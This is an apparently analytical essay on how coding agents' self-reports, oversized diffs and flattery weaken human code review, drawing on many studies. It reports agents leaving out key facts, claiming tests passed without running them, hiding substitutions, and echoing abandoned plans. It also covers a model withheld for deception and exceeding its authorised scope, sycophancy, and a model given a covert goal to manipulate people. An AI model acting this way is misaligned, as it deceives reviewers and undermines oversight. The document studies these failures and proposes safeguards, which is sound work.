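Standard tests of AI honesty would mostly miss this. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts misleading output from language models into fabrication (false content), omission (failure to provide relevant true information) and pragmatic distortion (technically true statements that mislead through framing, emphasis or implication). Of the 50 benchmarks it reviewed in April 2026, all tested fabrication, but only nine tested omission. Three touched on pragmatic distortion, and none made it the main focus.

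The reason is largely practical. Testing for fabrication requires a correct answer to compare with the model's. Testing for omission requires deciding in advance what the model should have mentioned, and testing for pragmatic distortion requires judging what a reader would infer. Shi and colleagues suggest adding a parallel version to existing factual tests to check whether the model reports all the relevant facts. Until such tests are common, a developer could train a model to make fewer false statements and see its honesty scores improve without knowing whether its reports had become more complete.

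### What coding agents leave out

The largest comparison of agents' reports with their actions comes from Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*. They used 5,851 coding sessions that developers had recorded in their own projects, about 83% of them with Claude Code. The execution logs contain 355,942 tool calls. A language model split each self-report into separate claims, and a combination of text-matching rules and a language model then looked for an action in the log that each claim referred to. The researchers defined omission as:

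omission = 1 − (actions that at least one claim refers to ÷ all actions in the log)

Average omission was 0.906, so a self-report mentioned about one action in eleven.

The scoring method accounts for much of this result. The median session contained 59 actions and the median report made four claims, and the method matched each claim to at most one action. A report with four claims about 59 actions therefore can't score below 1 − 4/59, or about 0.93, no matter which actions the agent chose to mention. The median score was 0.949. A sentence such as "I updated all the test files" would count as a mention of one action even if it accurately described twenty.

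Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also measured how much of the log a reader could reconstruct from the report. They gave a language model only the report and asked it to list the types of action the agent had taken, such as reading files, writing files or running commands. They scored each list with F1, a measure that drops if the list includes actions that didn't happen or misses ones that did. The average was 0.202, which is the basis for the claim that a reader can recover about a fifth of the log. Report length limits this score too, since a list of four correct entries would score only about 0.13 against a log of 59 actions. The model was also told not to add actions that the report didn't imply, so a developer who knows how such tasks usually go might reconstruct more.

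Reports on bad work were only slightly less complete than reports on good work. When developers later changed or removed the agent's code, the omission rate was about 1.6 percentage points higher, after adjusting for session length and the number of actions and claims. Nearly all reports leave out a lot, so a reviewer can't use an incomplete report as a warning sign.

### Reports that follow the plan

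The same study found that agents often departed from their own plans and, on average, never carried out 28% of the steps they had announced. To study these departures, the researchers took 2,327 sessions with a plan, a log and a report. They calculated how much of the report's sequence of action types matched the plan and subtracted how much of it matched the log. A positive score means that the report resembles the plan more closely than it resembles what the agent did.

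The median score was zero, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the work. But scores rose as execution departed further from the plan, with a correlation of 0.55. In the sessions with the greatest departures, reports tended to resemble the abandoned plan more than the work.

Part of this trend comes from how the researchers defined the score. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, anything in the report that fits the plan must also fit the log, so the score can't be positive. Positive scores are possible only when planned steps are missing from the log. We would therefore expect some upward trend even if agents never consulted their plans while writing reports, and the study doesn't show how much of the correlation remains after accounting for this. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich say that their data can't show why a report resembles the plan, and that the result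 doesn't show intent.

If the drift is real, it would matter most to developers who have already approved the plan. Someone who agreed to "cache the order page, then run the tests" and later reads a report that resembles that plan has little reason to check whether the model added or skipped steps.

The researchers also used a language model to measure how often reports made claims that the log did not support, but this measure failed validation. One researcher checked 99 claims against the logs without seeing the model's verdicts. The model had accepted 67% of these claims as supported, including 37 of the 63 that the researcher rejected. The researcher accepted 36%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.185. The researchers report the model's overall figure, 35% of claims unsupported, but draw no conclusion from it.

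Some of the individual cases are still informative. In one report, the agent said that all tests passed, although it had only searched through the test files and never run them. In another, the agent said it had pushed its changes to the shared copy of the project, but the log contained no such command. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich think the agents may well have believed these things. In the first case, the developer needed to know that nobody had run the tests, and an agent that has lost track of that fact can easily leave it out.

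### When an omission misleads

A summary is useful because it leaves out most of what is in the log. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that people normally assume a speaker has told them as much as the conversation requires. An omission misleads when the missing fact would affect the reader's decision and the reader, making this assumption, concludes that there was nothing to report.

The web shop's developer needs to know about the ownership check and would reasonably expect the agent to mention it, but doesn't need to know which files the agent opened or how many times it reran a command. Suppose the agent took 59 actions and its report mentions three. Adding a sentence about the check would lower the omission score only from 0.949 to 0.932, but it would probably change the developer's decision. A count of omitted actions is therefore a poor measure of whether a report is misleading.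 The understated scope that Gong and colleagues found in some pull requests is also a poor measure, since a description can leave out many files without leaving out anything that matters.

Undisclosed substitutions are a particularly clear case. *MCAIR* (Xu, Song et al., 2026) studies agents that can't complete a task as instructed, do something else, and report success. For example, an agent that can't open a file might find similar information on the web and write its answer as if it had used the file. The paper counts the report as faithful if it clearly discloses the substitution, and an otherwise identical report without that disclosure as unfaithful. It compares the report with the log and makes no claim about whether the agent meant to deceive anyone.

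People who use agents complain about inaccurate reports. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and built a taxonomy of 23 categories of "delegation failures", in which an agent handles a task in ways the user didn't expect. They used a language model to classify the posts and found 6,623 instances of failure. Of these, 10.3% were classified as agents misrepresenting what they did. In one post, an agent reported finishing work on 15 files, and the user later found that it had not updated one of them. Another 11.5% of the failures involved agents that departed from the expected course of work, often from a plan the user had approved.

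These figures are shares of complaints, so they don't measure how often agents fail. They probably also understate omissions, because people can't complain about omissions they haven't noticed. The taxonomy has no separate category for a report that is accurate but leaves out something important.

Mittal and colleagues then asked 73 experienced users to rate examples of these failures. Users expected the categories they considered more serious to be less noticeable (a correlation of −0.61 across the 23 categories), and they rated misrepresented actions as both serious and hard to notice. Each category had only 14 to 17 raters. Many of them were imagining the failure, so the ratings are evidence about what users expect. People may find a failure more alarming because they think they would miss it.

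### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the company did so because the model behaved more deceptively in testing than its predecessor and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. The model also tended to go beyond what users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on "how it communicates back to the user" about its work.

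These two faults make each other worse. A user who has not authorised an action has no reason to look for it, so the report may be their only chance of learning about it. The Indian newspaper Mint reported that the model had also improved by becoming less "lazy", meaning less inclined to slacken when a task became difficult. OpenAI faced a trade-off between making the model persistent and keeping it within its authority. A persistent agent will probably also find more workarounds, each of which it should report.

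According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI said it would look for the root cause, keep the same base model for later versions, and use reinforcement learning (training by reward) to encourage the correct behaviour. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November alongside a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol. In the tests reported in OpenAI's safety document, which the blogger Zvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two models performed about as well on most alignment measures as GPT-6 Astra, released a few months earlier, but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. OpenAI therefore measures at least one kind of omission.

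### Getting the missing facts to the reviewer

Requiring disclosure is the most direct remedy, because it doesn't depend on the reviewer suspecting an omission. Alan Mathios (2000) found that manufacturers of low-fat salad dressings in the United States put nutrition labels on them voluntarily, while many high-fat dressings had none. After labels became mandatory in the 1990s, the dressings with the most fat lost market share, which suggests that buyers had not already assumed the worst about unlabelled bottles.

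For an agent, the equivalent is a short set of fields that it must complete before a reviewer sees the request. One field might cover whether the change affects who can see customer data, with "yes", "no" and "not checked" as the only answers. The third option addresses Dye's problem because an agent that hasn't checked can say so. An agent that has checked can still give a false answer, but it can no longer leave the question unanswered, and the log or the diff may show that the answer is false.

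Fields only cover questions that someone thought to ask. They also need to be few, because long checklists did not help the reviewers that Braz and colleagues studied. They need short, fixed answers, because an agent could bury the important fact in a long free-text reply. An organisation could choose the fields by looking at what its past incident reports have in common.

Direct questions are more flexible, and their wording makes a large difference, at least with people. Julia Minson and colleagues (2018) had participants act as sellers of a music player that had crashed in the past. When the buyer asked only what they could say about it, fewer than one in ten mentioned the crashes. About six in ten did when the buyer asked them to confirm that it had no problems, and nearly nine in ten did when the buyer asked what problems it had. By analogy, "What does this change remove or weaken?"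 should be a better question for an agent than "Is there anything else I should know?" It also makes paltering harder than "Is the page secure?" does, because a list of the page's good features wouldn't answer it. A model eager to please may invent a problem when asked for one, so the reviewer should ask where in the diff it is.

The nearest evidence from AI agents comes from Xu and colleagues, who trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to estimate from a model's internal activity the risk that its report would claim success without support. When the estimate was high, the software prompted the agent to check whether the evidence supported its progress, whether it had failed to open a file or use a tool, and whether it had used a substitute that it needed to disclose. This reduced unfaithful reports by 40.6% on average. The three models were small and open, with 8 to 14 billion parameters,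 so the figure may not carry over to the models most companies use. The probe also requires access to a model's internals, which customers of a closed model don't have. They can still ask the same questions, but the experiment doesn't show how well this works without a probe to determine when to ask them.

Instructions given in advance can partly serve the same purpose. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that OpenAI advises developers to tell the model to state the assumptions it made and to write a final message that makes sense to someone who hasn't followed its progress. OpenAI also describes this model as more concise by default than earlier ones, which makes it more important to specify what the model must not leave out.

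A third remedy is to link each claim in the report to the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich distinguish claims about actions from claims about outcomes. A claim about an action, such as "I edited the order page", can link to the edit. A claim about an outcome, such as "All tests pass", needs a link to the command that ran the tests and its result, and an interface could flag the claim if no such command exists. Ordinary software, rather than a language model, should create these links wherever possible, because the language model in their study judged the agents' claims leniently. For work outside programming, Mittal and colleagues suggest screenshots or short video replays.

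Links of this kind help a reviewer check what the agent mentioned. To find omissions, the software has to list the actions that no claim refers to. The full list would be useless because it would contain most of the log, but a list of only the risky actions could be very short. In the 5,851 sessions, 1,148 actions, or about one for every five sessions, matched a pattern for commands that are hard to reverse, such as deleting a folder and everything in it. Software could show the reviewer every such command, whether or not the agent mentioned it. The deleted ownership check would not appear on that list because it was an ordinary file edit, so the web shop would also need a rule for changes to code that controls access.

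## Long diffs, file order and volume

Suppose the web shop's agent opens a pull request that changes 30 files, and its description lists every change. The removal of the ownership check is the eleventh of twenty bullet points. The developer has all the information they need to reject the removal, but only half an hour to find it among changes that are nearly all harmless.

A reviewer with half an hour has 18 seconds per line for a 100-line diff and 0.6 seconds per line for a 3,000-line one. In a longer diff, the reviewer is less likely to inspect the lines that matter and, if they do, less likely to notice a problem, because they have less time to work out what each line does. The agent may not intend this, since some jobs need a lot of code. But it decides how many files to change and how much to write in each, so it has a good deal of control over how much time the reviewer can give each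 line.

### Files at the end of the list

GitHub and most other review tools list changed files alphabetically, and reviewers tend to start at the top. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, collected 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects, of which 26,685 had review comments from people. Files further down the list received fewer comments. The correlation was modest (−0.20), but the pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for the size of each file's change, whether the file contained tests, and how many people commented. Shape of Code's *Impact of number of files on number of review comments* (2022), a blog post that reanalyses the same data, puts the drop at about 16% per file. At that rate, the fifth file would get about half as many comments as the first.

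These data can't show whether position causes reviewers to miss bugs, so Fregnan and colleagues also ran an experiment. They asked 106 people, mostly software developers, to review a Java change with five files of 44 to 63 lines each. One file contained a corner-case defect. According to the documentation, customers got a discount from membership level 2, but the code applied it only from level 3. Another file lacked a "break" statement, which doubled the cost of shipping to the United Kingdom. The researchers renamed the files so that each defect came first for one group and last for the other.

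Participants found the corner-case defect less often when its file came last (18 of 50, or 36%) than when it came first (34 of 56, or 61%). The odds of finding it, meaning the number of people who found it divided by the number who didn't, were 64% lower when the file came last (18/32, or 0.56) than when it came first (34/22, or 1.55).

For the missing "break", the figures were 26 of 50 when the file came first and 24 of 56 when it came last, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment shows that position affects one type of defect but does not settle whether it affects the other. Position may matter less for a missing "break" because it stands out from the lines around it, while the corner case requires the reader to compare the code with its documentation, which takes more concentration.

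Participants had the first file on screen for 8.58 minutes on average and the last for 6.09. Some of this gap may come from participants orienting themselves, since the review opens on the first file. Afterwards, nearly three quarters of participants said that position had not influenced whether they found each defect, and reviewers who believe this are unlikely to correct for the effect.

Bagirov, Derakhshanfar and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process*, also found a link between file position and comments in reviews of IntelliJ IDEA, a commercial programming tool made by their employer, JetBrains. The correlation was weaker (−0.12).

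### Larger changes and later bugs

If reviewers pay less attention to later files, more bugs should survive in them. Rahman, Codabux and Roy looked for this pattern in *Does Order Matter?* (2026), using 330,343 merged pull requests that each changed at least two files, from 182 projects. They examined files that were changed again in a later pull request. If the next pull request to change a file included a bug-fixing commit to it, they counted the file as having had a bug that the earlier review missed. They identified bug fixes by words such as "bug", "fix" and "crash" in the commit message.

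By this measure, 56.7% of files in position 1 were later involved in a bug fix, compared with 61.5% in position 30. This is a small difference across such a long list, and the correlation between position and later bugs was only 0.02. The measure is also very broad. It counted 57% of all the files as buggy, and some of the fixes must have dealt with defects that had nothing to do with the earlier change. The result fits the idea that later files get worse reviews, but it's weak evidence for it, and Rahman and colleagues describe it as an association. (They also cite the earlier experiment as showing that bugs in the first file were 64% more likely to be found. The 64% refers to odds, and to only one of the two defects.)

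Less expectedly, the rate of later bugs was above 60% for pull requests that changed two or three files, fell to 35.1% at ten files, and was above 59% again for the largest changes. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes may not give reviewers enough context. Many small pull requests may also be repairs to code that keeps breaking. Either way, a small pull request isn't necessarily safe, and the researchers warn against treating ten files as an ideal size.

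Files later involved in a bug fix had 17% higher odds of having received a comment in the earlier review. Reviewers probably comment more on complicated code, which is also where bugs tend to be, and there might have been even more bugs without the comments, so this doesn't show that comments are useless. But many comments are about style or clarity, so a long discussion under a file is poor evidence that someone has checked it for dangerous behaviour.

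Each extra file in a pull request lowered the odds that any given file received a comment by about 8.7%. To get a sense of what this could mean for a large change, suppose that 30% of files receive a comment when a pull request changes two files. The odds are then 0.3/0.7, or 0.429. A pull request with 30 files has 28 more, so the odds become:

0.429 × 0.913²⁸ ≈ 0.034

A file in a 30-file pull request has an estimated 3% chance of getting a comment, compared with about 17% in a ten-file pull request. On average, about one of the 30 files would get a comment, and fewer than two of the ten.

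This is an extrapolation, not a finding of the study. The starting figure of 30% is invented. The calculation also assumes that the odds fall at the same rate up to 30 files, whereas the study estimated one average rate across pull requests of every size. A reviewer may also read a file carefully without commenting on it. Still, the example shows how a small reduction per file can add up to very thin coverage.

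### Complexity as a strategy

An agent required to disclose a fact can still disclose it in a form that few people will work through. In *Complex Disclosure*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2018) tested how people use this freedom, with a variant of their guessing game about silence. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 10 and had to report it truthfully, but could present it as a single number or as a string of up to 20 numbers that added up to it. A computer generated the string, which could include negative numbers. The other player had 60 seconds to guess the secret number, and the incentives worked as in the earlier game.

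The 294 participants played 30 rounds. Players with a 1 or a 2 chose strings of at least 15 numbers more than 72% of the time, while players with a 9 or a 10 chose five numbers or fewer more than 72% of the time. Complexity helped players with low numbers, because guessers overestimated them. For strings of 16 to 20 numbers, the average secret number was 3.6 and the average guess was 4.2. If guessers had treated every long string as a sign of a low number, complexity would have unraveled in the same way as silence, and only players with a 1 would have had no reason to be clear.

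Most guessers seem to have understood the tactic. When the researchers later asked them to estimate the average secret number behind the longest strings, their mean answer was 2.5, which was too low. Only 12.6% of participants overestimated it, even though the guessers had guessed too high during the game.

Jin and colleagues think that overconfidence helps to explain this. Of the participants who took a short addition test, 33.8% overestimated how well they had done. Someone who hurriedly adds up a long string and gets 7 should suspect a mistake, because people with a 7 seldom hide it that way. An overconfident person trusts the sum and guesses 7. Players learned the true number after every round, and guessers improved somewhat over the 30 rounds, but complexity remained profitable. Similarly, a developer could distrust very large diffs in general and still trust their own quick reading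 of a particular one.

Companies may do something similar in their annual reports. Li (2008), in *Annual report readability, current earnings, and earnings persistence*, measured reports by length and by the Fog index, which estimates how many years of education a reader needs from word and sentence length. Companies with lower earnings filed longer reports that were harder to read. According to the University of Michigan's *Firms with hard-to-read annual reports have lower earnings*, the sample covered more than 55,000 firm-years (one company in one year), and Li suggested that managers may be choosing difficult prose to hide bad news.

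*Discussion of "Annual report readability, current earnings, and earnings persistence"* (Bloomfield, 2008) weighs several explanations for the pattern, including the innocent one that a bad year takes more explaining than a good one. Long diffs from agents are ambiguous in the same way, because a hard task can produce both a long diff and more mistakes without any attempt at concealment. The laboratory game removes this ambiguity, since nobody needed 20 numbers to report a 2, but its players were people with money at stake. Both studies show that bulk can influence readers who have good reason to be suspicious, but neither shows that AI agents use it this way.

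### More code and fewer comments per line

Reviewers now have much more to read than they did two years ago. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined the public GitHub projects of 224 organisations that work on AI. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the amount of code submitted by regular contributors rose by a median of 183%, nearly tripling.

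For pull requests without detectable AI use, the share that received a formal review from another person stayed at about 80%. But by mid-2026, people were leaving 46% as many comments per thousand changed lines on these pull requests as in early 2024. On pull requests with detectable AI use, the figure was 36%. An organisation that tracks only whether each change had a reviewer would see almost no difference.

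These numbers are roughly what we would expect if reviewers wrote about as many comments as before but spread them over far more code. This inference is crude because the code and comment figures cover different sets of pull requests. Automated checks may also have taken over some of the small points people used to raise. The drop in coverage was clearer for accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter, most likely with the help of automation. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024 and less than 30% by 2026. In a fixed set of active projects, the 2026 figure was about 40%.

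Developers describe the same pressure. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026. Of those who answered the relevant questions, 47% said that they met changes that were too large at least half the time, and 35% said as often that they had reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted. Developers who had worked before AI-assisted coding also compared the two periods:

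| Experience since AI-assisted coding | More often or harder | Less often or easier |
|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| Keeping up with the number of reviews | 56% | 22% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
| The description lacked needed context | 20% | 47% |

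The last row is the exception. Descriptions seem to have improved while the changes themselves have grown, so reviewers are more tempted to read the description and skim the code. Some interviewees used to save attention by looking less closely at work from colleagues with a good record, but they can no longer rely on this because they can't tell how much of a change the colleague has read. Another interviewee said of authors in a rush that "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

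These are self-reports from one company, and only 9% of the people invited took part, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. Data from firms that sell tools to software teams show a similar pattern. Faros AI's *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026), based on two years of records from 22,000 developers, reports that pull requests grew by 51% and that the median review took five times as long. Hyrax (2026), another vendor, cites a 31.3% rise in merges without any review. It also cites figures from LinearB's *2026 Software Engineering Benchmarks Report* (2026) showing that a quarter of AI-assisted pull requests exceed 400 lines, compared with 157 lines for unassisted ones.

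Organisations can add to the pressure by setting output targets. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company that had committed to doubling merged pull requests per engineer. According to Newman and colleagues' summary, review load grew along with output, and AI review largely replaced human review.

AI assistance has not obviously solved the problem for human reviewers. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 78% of respondents said that AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% that it had made them faster. But those who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, probably because overloaded reviewers are the most likely to seek help. AI comments also add to the reading, and 53% of respondents found them too long or complicated at least half the time. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*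 (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which reviewers with AI assistance raised more minor issues but found no additional serious defects.

Reviewers who check changes one at a time can also miss their combined effect. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees found this when several interdependent pull requests were open at once.

### Making large changes easier to review

The simplest remedy is a size limit. Software can enforce one before a person reviews the change, and the agent can't get around it by persuasion. Only 18% of respondents in Newman and colleagues' survey had used such a limit or seen one in use, and 11% put it among the two most helpful strategies they knew, compared with 27% for a self-review by the author before submission and 26% for more context on what the author intended. The survey recorded opinions and didn't measure whether any strategy led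 reviewers to catch more defects.

A size limit on pull requests can backfire if the agent splits one change into fifteen fragments. The reviewer then has the same amount of code to read and less idea of how it fits together, which may partly explain the high bug rates in very small pull requests. It is better for each pull request to do one complete thing, and to treat exceeding the limit as a sign that it may be doing several.

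Separating unrelated changes is therefore at least as important as limiting size. Suppose the web shop's agent speeds up the order page and also renames a function that 25 other files use. The renaming makes up most of the diff but adds almost no risk. If the agent puts it in a separate pull request, the developer can have ordinary software repeat the renaming and check that the result is identical, instead of reading all 25 files. The other pull request is then short enough for the deleted ownership check to stand out. None of the studies above tested separating changes this way, but it gives the developer less to read without hiding anything.

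If a change has to be large, the review tool can still put the riskiest files first. In an earlier survey by Rahman and colleagues, only 10.2% of 1,355 developers considered alphabetical order the best option. But it is hard to know which files are risky. Bagirov and colleagues tried putting the files with the most changed lines first, which moved the files that reviewers had commented on only slightly closer to the top. On a scale where 1 means that a commented file always comes first, the score rose from 0.538 to 0.560. The test may understate the benefit, because those reviewers had seen the files in alphabetical order and commented more on the early ones.

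For the web shop, putting the largest edits first could make the dangerous edit even easier to miss, since it was only a few lines long. A better rule would put code that controls access, payments or customer data at the top, even if little of it has changed. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that code authors could also tell reviewers where to start. Independent software should set the order when the author is an agent, because an agent, unlike a trusted colleague, might direct attention away from its own mistakes.

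Reordering the files does not increase the total attention reviewers give them, and some file still has to come last. If a change needs two reviewers, they could start at opposite ends of the list.

Rahman and colleagues also recommend indicators that show which files a reviewer has opened, marked as reviewed, commented on or left untouched. These would make it harder to mistake ten comments on one file for a review of all 30. If the developer is about to approve the order-page change without having opened the file with the ownership check, the tool could warn them. But a reviewer can open a file without understanding it, and people in a hurry may click through the list to clear the warnings. An indicator would be more informative if it recorded how long each file was on the screen, as the software in Fregnan and colleagues' experiment did, though it still wouldn't show whether the reviewer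 had noticed a problem.

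## Flattery and emotional appeals

A developer who has read the diff and found the deleted ownership check still has to reject the change. People bring their social habits to conversations with machines, so an agent's messages can make a refusal feel rude, cruel or disloyal, even though the agent has no career to damage and can redo the work in minutes. Suppose the pull request opens by thanking the developer for a brilliant plan, or ends by saying that the agent put its heart into the work and would be crushed to see it thrown away. Neither message contains any information about who can read customers' orders, but either could make the developer a little more inclined to approve the change and raise the problem later.

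Flattery can also affect the earlier steps. A developer who likes and trusts an agent may open fewer of its diffs and may explain away oddities in the ones they open. With the invented figures used earlier, if flattery cut inspection from 50% to 40% and objection from 90% to 80%, the chance of stopping the harm would fall from 27% to about 19%. Most of that loss would come from diffs the developer never opened.

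No published study appears to have compared reviewers' decisions on the same change with and without flattery or emotional appeals. The evidence comes from people who were discussing personal conflicts, politics or money with a chatbot, playing a game with a computer, or switching off a robot. It gives good reason to think that flattery and emotional appeals could sway a reviewer, but it isn't enough to estimate by how much.

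Clifford Nass, Youngme Moon and Paul Carney (1999) had people work with a computer and then rate its performance. People who entered their ratings on that same computer rated it more favorably than people who used a different computer or a paper form. A developer who types a rejection into the agent's own chat window is in much the same position as the first group.

### Praise that people know is insincere

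Praise can influence people even when they know it means nothing. In an experiment by B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass (1997), 41 people played a guessing game with a computer that commented on their contributions. Some believed that its praise reflected how well they had done, while others knew that the computer would praise them whatever they did. Both groups responded in much the same way. They felt better about their own performance, and about the computer, than a group that got only generic feedback, though the groups were small.

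Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta (2010) offer an explanation. In their experiments, a shop complimented people on their sense of style while plainly trying to sell them clothes. When people thought about the compliment, they discounted it because of the shop's motive. But they also kept their more favourable first reaction, and it influenced them more than their later judgment did. Similarly, a reviewer could dismiss an agent's praise as a verbal tic and still think slightly better of its work.

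People also tend not to notice flattery from chatbots. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, showed 34 people eleven conversations, each with a manipulative reply and a neutral one. Participants readily spotted privacy intrusions and signs of a commercial agenda. But they often missed flattery and politeness or treated them as normal chatbot behaviour, especially when they were concentrating on a task or doubted their own judgement, as code reviewers commonly do. Some participants recognised a manipulative pattern and liked it anyway because it was comforting or convenient.

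### How training on approval produces flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or praise people at the expense of accuracy. The standard explanation is that assistants learn it from human preferences during training. People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one, and a second model, called a preference model, learns to predict their choices. Training then pushes the assistant towards answers that the preference model scores highly. If people even slightly prefer answers that agree with them, the assistant can learn to agree.

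Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that five AI assistants were consistently sycophantic across four kinds of task. In existing data on human preferences, people were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's views. Both people and preference models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one, and optimising answers for a preference model's score sometimes made them less truthful.

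*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three collections of human preferences with a grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between collections. The largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. People therefore don't always reward flattery, and training a model to agree less in general would also make it worse at confirming things that are true. Even a small bias toward validation in the data can matter, though, because training optimises for whatever earns a higher score.

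On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. In its first statement, quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that training had given too much weight to users' immediate "thumbs up" ratings.

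OpenAI approved the launch even though some of its expert testers thought the new version's behaviour felt slightly off. Users in small trials had seemed to like it, and the company had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI treated the model's popularity as evidence that it was good, which is a poor inference when the fault is a tendency to please people.

OpenAI reported that GPT-5, released in August 2025, included changes designed to reduce sycophancy. The model was still substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT, a benchmark which tests how models respond to people asking for personal advice. Newer models can be sycophantic too. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 1,000 scenarios, with another language model playing the user, and scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on 15 manipulation strategies. Sycophantic feedback was among the three most frequent strategies,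 with an average score above 3. The scenarios gave each model an objective that the simulated user couldn't see, so the results don't show how often models flatter people in ordinary use.

The same benchmark suggests that more capable models don't inevitably use flattery and other manipulative tactics. Four of the five models with the highest general scores also had the highest manipulation scores of all the models tested, averaging more than 30 out of 150. The exception was GPT-5.4, and Yue and colleagues suggest that differences in training may explain its lower score.

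A coding agent could learn to flatter the same way a chatbot does, if developers are slightly more likely to merge changes whose descriptions compliment their plan.

### What agreement does to judgement

Agreement is a less obvious kind of flattery than compliments, but it may do more damage. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how models respond when people describe something they have done or plan to do. Across 11 models, the AI endorsed the user's action 49% more often than people did. One set of 2,000 cases came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that the user was wrong in every case, but the models sided with the user in 51% of them.

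Three experiments with 2,405 people then measured the effects. In two, participants imagined being in one of these conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model over eight turns. On a seven-point scale, people who got sycophantic replies rated themselves as more in the right, by 2.04 and 1.53 points in the imagined conflicts and 1.04 points in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1.45, 1.03 and 0.49 points. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one.

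Participants also preferred the model that misled them. They rated its replies as 9–15% better, reported trusting it 6–9% more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Some described it as objective or fair when it had only repeated their own view.

The experiments had no neutral condition because participants tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. One group heard that they were right and the other that they were wrong, so some difference between them was to be expected. The results show how much people's judgement depends on the verdict they get, but not how much of the effect comes from flattery rather than ordinary advice.

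This can also apply to reviewers who helped decide what the agent would do. The developer in the web shop, for example, wrote the request and approved the plan. If the agent has since told them that caching the order page was an excellent decision, rejecting the result means admitting that they approved a plan without asking about security. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophancy made people less willing to make this kind of admission. Reviewers who had no part in the plan should be less affected.

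An agent's agreement can also make a reviewer's questions less useful. Suppose the developer has a vague worry about access and writes, "The login covers this, right?" A sycophantic agent says yes, and the developer now has what looks like a second opinion but is only their own guess repeated. The developer may then miss the deleted lines, which the worry might otherwise have led them to find. This is another reason to ask what the change removes or weakens, because that question doesn't reveal which answer the developer wants.

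Simple remedies may have limited effect. In one experiment, whether the reply was warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like made no significant difference to people's judgements. Taking the exclamation marks out of an agent's messages may therefore accomplish little if the agent still tells the developer that they were right. In another experiment, people trusted a reply less when they were told it came from an AI rather than a person, but it influenced their judgement just as much.

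### Fear, guilt and doubt in the DeepMind experiments

Flattery works by pleasing the reviewer, while other appeals work through fear, guilt or suspicion. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the largest set of experiments on these other appeals, with 10,101 people in nine studies, one for each combination of three domains (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the United Kingdom, the United States and India). The studies used Gemini 3 Pro.

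Each participant gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, for example on a policy or on how to divide an investment between two funds. A third of them then read information cards that favoured one side. The rest talked for at least five turns with the model, which had a covert goal of moving them towards one side. For half of these participants, the researchers also instructed the model to use particular manipulative cues. For the other half, they gave it the goal without the cues and told it not to deceive anyone or make up information. Participants then gave their opinion again and decided whether to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment.

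The table gives the share of people who switched sides, among those who initially opposed the position the cards or the model promoted.

| Domain | Information cards | Model with a covert goal | Model with a covert goal and instructed cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In policy and finance, talking to the model changed many more minds than reading the cards. In health, a model with only the covert goal did no better than the cards. Participants found it repetitive and less knowledgeable on that subject, and the health cards were also unusually persuasive.

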